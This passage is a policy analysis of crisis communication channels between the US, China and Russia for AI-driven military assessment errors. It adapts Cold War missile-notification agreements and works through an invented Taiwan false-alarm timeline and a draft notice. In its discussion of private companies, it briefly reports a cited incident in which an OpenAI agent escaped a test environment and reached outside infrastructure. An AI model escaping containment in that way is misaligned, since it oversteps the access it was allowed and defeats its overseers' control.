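The proposals also differ on who should operate the line. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political shocks may disrupt military contacts more easily. They suggest the State Department, which already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with leading AI developers. China could pair its foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, its lead AI regulator. Godek and Elmgren would keep a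 military branch and adapt existing defense channels for AI problems in the physical world. A military branch seems better for crisis assessments, since a civilian regulator might not know which systems the military was using.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that China may not answer. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. They add that China did not use the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defense ministries, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even if China were willing to talk, setting up a call on that line takes 48 hours' notice.

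Ruhl, however, cites reports that the defense link helped reassure China during a war scare in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack. He thinks China's silence in other crises is a reason to build a habit of using hotlines. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency messages, so that the operators know each other and the equipment works. Routine use would probably help with small technical incidents, but it is much less clear that it would help in a serious crisis, because China seems to have stayed silent deliberately to signal displeasure. China canceled military contacts after Pelosi's visit, including the maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model, although they later resumed.

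A second objection is that Beijing might demand concessions for taking part. Elmgren and Koh answer that neither side can demand concessions for a channel that both want, and they see signs that both governments are becoming worried. In the United States, concern followed Anthropic's limited release of a powerful model called Mythos. In China, the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The September agreement on a channel partly supports their argument. However, the first dialogue session took place under the trade consultations, alongside tariff talks, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks even if both sides still wanted them.

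Some critics think the two governments lack the shared understanding that a channel would need. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they have no common criteria for notifying each other and no agreed idea of how to respond. Even with a channel, a technical accident could then look like an attack. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries are poor at collecting reports of AI incidents at home, but argue that waiting for this to improve would take too long. They seem right not to wait, since an unused channel takes few resources to maintain and the two sides can work out definitions while they test it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that.

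A harder problem is that distrust makes reports of accidents difficult to believe. Elmgren and Koh would send accidents through the channel and handle hostile acts by states elsewhere. If an American AI program broke into a Chinese power company, however, officials in Beijing would not know whether it was an accident or an attack, and a government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident. Washington could make its claim more believable by sending something a deliberate attacker would want to keep secret, such as the program's access methods or instructions for shutting it down. That would be much more useful than an apology, but it might also reveal how the American system works, which Chan expects governments to protect.

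## Which elements could be carried over to AI-driven crisis assessments

Both sides can observe a missile launch, but an AI-driven crisis assessment is internal to one government. When Washington announces an ICBM test, Russian satellites and radars can show within minutes whether a missile flew on the right day from the right place. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI system had wrongly predicted a Chinese attack, Beijing could see what American forces had done in response, but not the prediction. Inspectors could not confirm the prediction either. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), no existing framework credibly handles the certification and verification of military AI.

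A notice about an assessment would also reveal more than a launch notice, which discloses little beyond the timing. For example, a notice that an AI system had misread pictures of a Chinese port would show Beijing that the United States watches that port, that its commanders act on an AI system's analysis of the pictures, and that bad pictures can mislead the system.

The missile record is hard to apply to AI-driven assessments. The launch notification agreement has worked best, but it covers events that both sides can see. A faulty AI assessment most resembles a false missile warning, because each appears only on one side's screens. Neither government is publicly known to have reported a false warning under the 1971 agreement's notification requirement.

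Governments may have more time to exchange notices about AI-driven assessments than about missile launches. A missile warning leaves a president under 10 minutes to respond, while a wrong estimate of a rival's intentions could go uncorrected for hours or days, long enough for a written message to arrive. But AI may shorten that time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. American and Chinese security experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

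Nobody has yet tried the missile-warning arrangements on AI assessments, so the judgments below about how well each one would transfer are inferences from the missile record unless attributed to a named author.

### Promises about one's own systems

Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, in which each side promises to maintain its own safeguards, is the easiest element to copy. Washington and Beijing have more or less copied it. Their 2024 statement on human control covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a broader understanding from the Shenzhen meeting that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

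A human can be involved and still believe a wrong estimate. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle of human involvement necessary but insufficient, partly because leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) that when AI merges many data sources into one picture, it "may create false confidence" in what leaders see.

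A better pledge might borrow from the American rule of dual phenomenology, which requires two sources of warning that rely on different physical principles. Each government could promise not to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces on an AI-driven assessment alone, and to look first for evidence that the same system had not selected or processed. This would catch many errors in the system's inputs and inferences, but it would be hard to apply honestly, because AI may soon have selected or processed nearly everything an analyst reads.

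The 1971 article is a strong precedent for signing such a pledge, since both sides accepted it while the SALT talks were still deadlocked over weapons. But neither side ever had to show the other its safeguards, so the article is a poor precedent for relying on the pledge. Kimball wants militaries to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations, with independent audits, which would go well beyond anything in the missile agreements.

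### The duty to report a fault

Ruhl proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 agreement. The 1971 wording would transfer without much difficulty, as would the 1976 improvement that requires a side to answer when it receives a report of unidentified objects.

The trigger for sending a notice would not carry over to AI-driven crisis assessments. A missile warning is either true or false, and officers usually know which within half an hour. It is harder to call an estimated 56% chance that China will attack within 48 hours wrong. If no attack comes, the system may have erred, or China may have changed its mind. An estimate that changes every hour will also contain small errors nearly all the time, and nobody would want a notice about each of them.

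Alternatively, the duty to notify could depend on something the other side can see. A government would have to notify its rival whenever it raised the readiness of its forces because of an AI-driven assessment and then withdrew the assessment. The rival would already know about the bombers or ships and could ask for an explanation if no notice came. But it could not tell whether an AI system had been involved, so a government that wanted to avoid disclosure could say the activity was a drill.

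Reports of interference would be harder to carry over. If Washington discovered during a crisis with China that someone had planted false messages in its intelligence feeds, China would be the most likely culprit, and reporting the interference to Beijing would confirm that it had worked. Such a report makes most sense when the evidence points to a third party that wants the two sides to fight. Moscow had a similar worry in 1970, when it asked for measures against "provocative attack".

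Overall the 1971 duty is a weak precedent. The text is useful, but Washington did not act on it in November 1979.

### Notice of tests and exercises

The European Leadership Network wants notices for exercises that involve autonomous systems or forces with both nuclear and conventional roles. This is close to what already works, because an exercise with a few hundred drones is as visible as a missile test and the other side can compare the notice with what it observes. Washington and Beijing could also build on their nonbinding 2014 understanding about notifying each other of major military activities, which *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes.

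Advance notices of military activity could improve AI-driven assessments. If the notices follow a standard format, the receiving government can feed them into its own system, which would then account for, for example, ships due to gather off a certain coast next week. That might prevent more mistakes than any message sent after the fact.

An AI system that discounts announced exercises is easier to deceive. In February 2022, Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus, where they had come for an announced exercise. An exercise notice can disguise an entire army, far more than the single missile a launch notice can disguise. The receiver should therefore treat the notice as one piece of evidence and check for preparations an exercise does not need, such as large stocks of blood and fuel.

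Ruhl also suggests notices of major training runs, in which developers build new AI models, and of new military systems that use AI. The precedent mostly fails here because a training run takes place inside a data center and has no launch point or impact area. The rival could not match the notice to anything it observed, and might learn a good deal about its competitor's progress. Ruhl also mentions a proposal from the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, for an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. This seems more promising because drones and ships that meet at sea can at least observe each other.

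### Forms, desks and unscheduled messages

The risk reduction centers work quickly because their officers send preauthorized messages in an agreed form. Elmgren and Koh want a standard template for AI incidents too, and suggest drawing on existing ones, such as the OECD's common reporting framework.

Those templates suit civilian accidents, and a military one would have to be written almost from scratch. Getting permission to send the messages is a greater difficulty. The messages sent without fresh approval have mostly covered scheduled launches and counts of weapons, while messages about false warnings went by hotline and needed the president's consent. A White House seems very unlikely to let a duty officer admit to a faulty intelligence system during a standoff over Taiwan.

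A short first notice might be acceptable if it described only what the other side can already see, said that commanders have withdrawn the assessment behind it, and left explanations for later. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a similar crisis notification for the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The receiving system would flag it automatically so that officials there start talking to each other at once. The preauthorized form is a very strong precedent for routine messages but has not been tested for embarrassing ones.

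The staffed desk could be carried over almost unchanged. It needs people on duty at both ends, a translator, a list of officials to contact at any hour, and a test of the connection every two hours. Elmgren and Koh outline an AI risk reduction center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the government's AI testing center, modeled on the present pairing of a diplomat and a military officer. For crisis assessments, the deputy should probably still be a military officer, since a testing expert would have trouble finding the right general in the middle of the night.

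A desk also needs routine messages, or its staff will only get practice sending test signals. New START generated several a day. No AI agreement does the same, and exercise notices may be the best substitute.

On September 11, 2001, the United States told Moscow that its alert was not directed at Russia. The feature most worth copying is that the message concerned an action rather than an assessment, so the United States did not have to reveal anything about its warning systems. But the attacks that caused that alert were shown on television and had nothing to do with Russia. If an AI system wrongly predicted a Chinese attack, the resulting alert would be directed at China, and a message denying this would be false.

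A better model is probably the 2020 call in which Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reassured a Chinese general who feared an American attack. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon learned what was worrying the Chinese military. A government can hardly correct a rival's mistaken assessment without knowing about it. The two cases together are a fairly good precedent, though both depended on one senior official deciding to act.

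### Officers in one room

The Colorado center's approach does not carry over to live AI assessments. Russian officers there saw reports of rocket launches, but Chinese officers at an equivalent desk would see what American intelligence thinks about China. Even when the center shared only missile data, Russia joined only after the Americans stopped demanding that it show its own data.

Officers could still work together on invented or old data. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue whose functions include consultation and review after an incident, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants war games designed for AI in nuclear command systems. If American and Chinese officers played one of these games together, with made-up intelligence, each side would learn how the other reads an ambiguous alert. That seems worth doing, but it is training, and the Colorado center is only a loose precedent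 for it.

The June 2000 memorandum's rule that neither side names its sources protects what intelligence agencies most want to keep secret, but it would suit AI-driven crisis assessments poorly. The rule was workable in principle for launch reports because they consisted of facts, such as a time and a place, that the other side could compare with its own. A judgment is nearly worthless without its sources. If Washington told Moscow that it put the chance of a Chinese attack at 56%, Moscow would not know how to use the number.

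The exchange of facts about each side's own forces could carry over, for instance a notice that two ships will pass a certain strait on Thursday. A government could also tell its rival that a particular recording is fake without explaining how it knows. The memorandum's confidentiality article would help in both cases, since it barred each side from giving the information to third states or using it for any other purpose. But the two countries never exchanged any data under the memorandum, so it is a precedent only for how to draft an agreement.

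The same memorandum planned to widen the exchange in three phases, each with the approval of a Joint Commission. Starting small is also common advice for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists lists incremental confidence-building as a policy option and warns against assuming that an AI version of the nuclear nonproliferation system would be easy to create. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further and would limit the US–Chinese talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations.

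A commission with a veto over each phase can stall the whole exchange, and the Moscow plan never got far enough to test the idea. With AI, definitions may also be out of date before the second phase begins. The risk reduction centers are a better model. They added new kinds of message one agreement at a time, so a dispute about a new category did not endanger the old ones.

### An invented false alarm

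*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) describes a near-disaster between the two powers that may be a real case. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarizes an op-ed that seems to be about the same episode and notes that nobody has independently verified the account, so an invented case is safer to reason from.

Suppose that, in the invented Taiwan standoff, old pictures cause the jump in the American system's hourly estimate. Minute 0 is 14:00 UTC.

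| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | After maintenance, an archive feeds 300 pictures of last year's Chinese landing exercise into the live system with today's date |
| 6 | The hourly estimate jumps from 1% to 56% |
| 14 | The American regional commander orders bomber crews on Guam to start their engines and two destroyers to leave Yokosuka, in Japan |
| 25 | Chinese officers intercept radio traffic about the bombers, and a Chinese AI system raises its own estimate of an American strike |
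| 33 | China starts moving mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons |
| 38 | American satellites detect the launchers, and the American estimate rises to 80% |
| 41 | An analyst notices a crane in the pictures that the port took down in the spring |
| 46 | Technicians remove the pictures, and the estimate falls to 15% |
| 48 | The commander cancels the orders, and a duty officer sends Beijing a notice |
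| 51 | An operator in Beijing confirms receipt |
| 62 | The translation reaches the Chinese military command |
| 70 | The bombers shut down their engines |
| 80 | China stops moving the launchers |

A human made every military decision here, so neither government broke its promise to keep humans involved.

The most dangerous moment is probably minute 38. Until then the American estimate rested on old pictures. Afterwards it also rested on real Chinese launchers, which were moving because of the American bombers. So removing the old pictures did not bring the estimate back to 1%, and a cautious commander could have seen an estimate of 15% and kept the bombers running. China's estimate was reasonable throughout, given what its officers could see.

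The duty officer could have broken this loop by telling Beijing earlier, at minute 14, that American bombers were starting their engines as a precaution and had no orders to attack. But Washington then thought an attack was likely and would not have wanted to describe its preparations to the attacker. The duty in Article 3 of the 1971 agreement has the same narrow window between believing a warning and dismissing it.

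The notice at minute 48 went out quickly because the officer didn't need permission to send it. If the White House had needed to approve it, Chinese launchers would have kept moving in the meantime. The Defense Telephone Link would not have helped, because calls must be arranged 48 hours ahead.

### A draft notice

The following form shows what the officer might have sent. Its fixed fields come from launch notices, and its request for a reply comes from the 1976 codes.

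| Field | Entry | How Beijing could check it | How Beijing could doubt or exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and time | Special notice: withdrawn assessment, 14:48 UTC | Both sides hold the same form | Washington might use the form to cover real preparations |
| What we did | From 14:14 UTC, bombers on Guam started engines and two destroyers began leaving Yokosuka | Satellites and radio intercepts | If Beijing saw a third ship leave, it will wonder why the list omits it |
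| Why | Commanders acted on an AI-assisted assessment and have withdrawn it | No way to check | Beijing learns that AI output can get bombers ready within minutes |
| Kind of fault | Wrong input data (other choices: wrong inference, suspected tampering, not known) | No way to check | Beijing may try planting false data itself |
| Orders | Nobody has ordered an attack | No way to check | An attacker would write the same |
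| What you should see next | Bombers shut down by 15:10 UTC; destroyers back in port by 18:00 UTC | Direct observation | Beijing could use those hours to move its own forces |
| Request | Confirm receipt; tell us of any change in your own readiness | Not applicable | Beijing may see the question as spying |
| Next message | By 16:00 UTC | Whether it arrives | An innocent delay would look like a trick |

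The form leaves out the name of the AI system, its maker, the port in the pictures and the 56% figure. Beijing does not need these details to understand what happened. The 56% figure could also do harm, because Chinese leaders might take it as an admission of how close the United States had come to striking.

The sixth field matters most because it turns a claim that Beijing cannot check into a prediction that it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the bombers are about to attack. If an attacker would send the same notice, the notice alone leaves the chance at 10%, as with any denial of a missile attack. But suppose the United States would shut the engines down on time in 90% of cases if it were not planning to attack, and in only 10% if it were. When the officer sees the bombers shut down, the chance of an attack falls to about 1.2%.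 The crews could start the engines again, so the reassurance lasts only about as long as it would take them to get ready.

Washington can send the sixth field only if it is willing to stand its forces down before it is certain that the danger has passed, while Chinese launchers are still out of their garrisons. The promise to stand down should therefore cover only the measures taken that day, not normal readiness.

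### Objections to AI notices

A government could prepare a real attack and falsely blame an AI system for the visible signs, hoping that the rival relaxes. The form limits this danger somewhat, because a rival that waits for the bombers to shut down risks little by reading the notice. A subtler danger is that a government could alert its forces, apologize, and do it again a week later, learning each time how the other side reacts. A single notice would not prevent that, but a joint review of past notices would at least reveal the pattern.

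A false excuse can sometimes help defuse a crisis. If a Chinese drone deliberately crosses into Japanese airspace and Beijing later blames its software, Washington may find it convenient to accept the explanation and let both sides back down.

Intelligence agencies would probably object most to revealing weaknesses. If a notice attributes a fault to wrong input data, an enemy may try to supply more of it. The sender could list the kind of fault as "not known", which would often be true in the first hour. The European Leadership Network's rule that talks should not seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems also supports withholding such details. But a vague notice is less convincing, so the sender has to choose between protecting secrets and being believed. Disclosure may matter less if the secret would get out anyway, as it did after the false warning of November 1979.

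The channel could also create false reassurance in at least three ways. Commanders might rely more on AI systems if they thought a notice could always undo a mistake. A receiving government might treat a notice as proof that no attack was coming, although it shows only that the sender has dropped one reason for its alert. The sender may also have been wrong to withdraw the assessment. For example, an attacker could plant an obvious error among true reports so that analysts find it and discard the whole warning.

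The first of these resembles a view Freeman and McFarland attribute to Chinese leaders, that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders" and encourage risky American behavior near China. That worry seems overdone for a desk that sends a few forms a day, because few commanders would gamble on a rival believing them. The planted error is the most serious of the three, and the best protection against it is to rerun the assessment without the bad data, as the technicians did at minute 46, instead of assuming that one error explains everything.

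Private companies pose a problem that did not arise under the missile agreements. Governments built the Cold War warning systems and could speak for them. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that private firms lead AI research and that Washington has limited influence over its direction. A company could change a model that the Pentagon uses and introduce a fault that only its engineers understand. Companies can also cause incidents even when no military customer is involved. The European Leadership Network cites the OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, sees the same incident as a reason sustained communication has become more important.

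The remedy is fairly simple for military systems. The 1971 agreement bound governments, and a government with a duty to notify can pass part of it on to suppliers by contract, for instance by requiring them to report faults within an hour. Covering civilian incidents would require a law, and neither government could promise prompt notice of them until it had one. Contracts will not resolve every conflict between a company and its government. The roundtable's organizers cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 as an example of the tension that arises when the two are not aligned.

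### With Moscow and with Beijing

The United States and Russia have the machinery to start exchanging messages about AI-assisted assessments almost at once. Their centers are open and can already carry goodwill messages, and a short new protocol could add a category for these assessments. Some cases may already fall under the 1971 agreement. Article 3, on interference with warning systems, would arguably apply if someone tampered with an AI system that processes missile-warning data. It would not cover a system that estimates intentions from intercepted messages.

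Washington and Moscow lack a political process because they have no AI dialogue. Russian forces are fighting a country that the United States has armed, so officers on each side have good reasons to misread the other and to reveal nothing. Narrow technical exchanges seem able to survive this hostility. When Putin put his nuclear forces on special duty in 2022, Washington postponed an ICBM test and kept its own alert level unchanged, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount, while the routine notices continued. Adding a new category of notice to a working link would probably be easier than negotiating a separate agreement.

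US and Chinese leaders have promised a channel for AI incidents, but there is no staffed desk, and the two governments have little practice exchanging routine notices. Tsinghua CISS complains that China has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the AI dialogue, which leaves the Americans to shape it.

Freeman and McFarland explain why the Russian model may not fit China. Lower-level Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government, and nobody wants to reply until the top leadership has decided on an answer, which can take days. After the 2001 collision, the American ambassador waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to take his call. The scenario is therefore optimistic in having an operator in Beijing confirm receipt within three minutes. The idea that China would let a duty officer send a notice of its own is also optimistic.

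To ease this, they take up Ruhl's suggestion that the link carry only text and let an operator acknowledge a message without giving a formal reply. The sender would know the message had arrived, and the operator would not have committed Beijing to anything. This seems the most useful change to the missile-era design, and it would cost very little.

There is also some reason to think Beijing would read such a notice. China welcomed American reassurance in 2020, when it feared an attack, but ignored American calls after the 2023 balloon incident, when it did not. An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) says that China typically prefers private, direct, bilateral contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation. Chinese officers who had just seen American bombers start their engines would have that worry.

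China already exchanges launch notices with Russia, and agreements of 1996 and 1997 with Russia and three Central Asian states provide for sharing data on forces near their borders. It shares less with the United States, perhaps because it sees itself as the weaker side. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that the imbalance of power keeps China from being as open as the United States. Under those conditions, China would be especially reluctant to admit that its AI systems had failed.

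The work should therefore start differently with each country. With Russia, the natural first step is a new type of message on the existing line. With China, it is probably notice of exercises with autonomous systems, sent over a text link outside crises, because sending such notices involves no admission of fault and gives the operators something to do. In a 2023 paper quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, Beijing insisted on putting crisis prevention ahead of crisis control, a principle these notices would fit.
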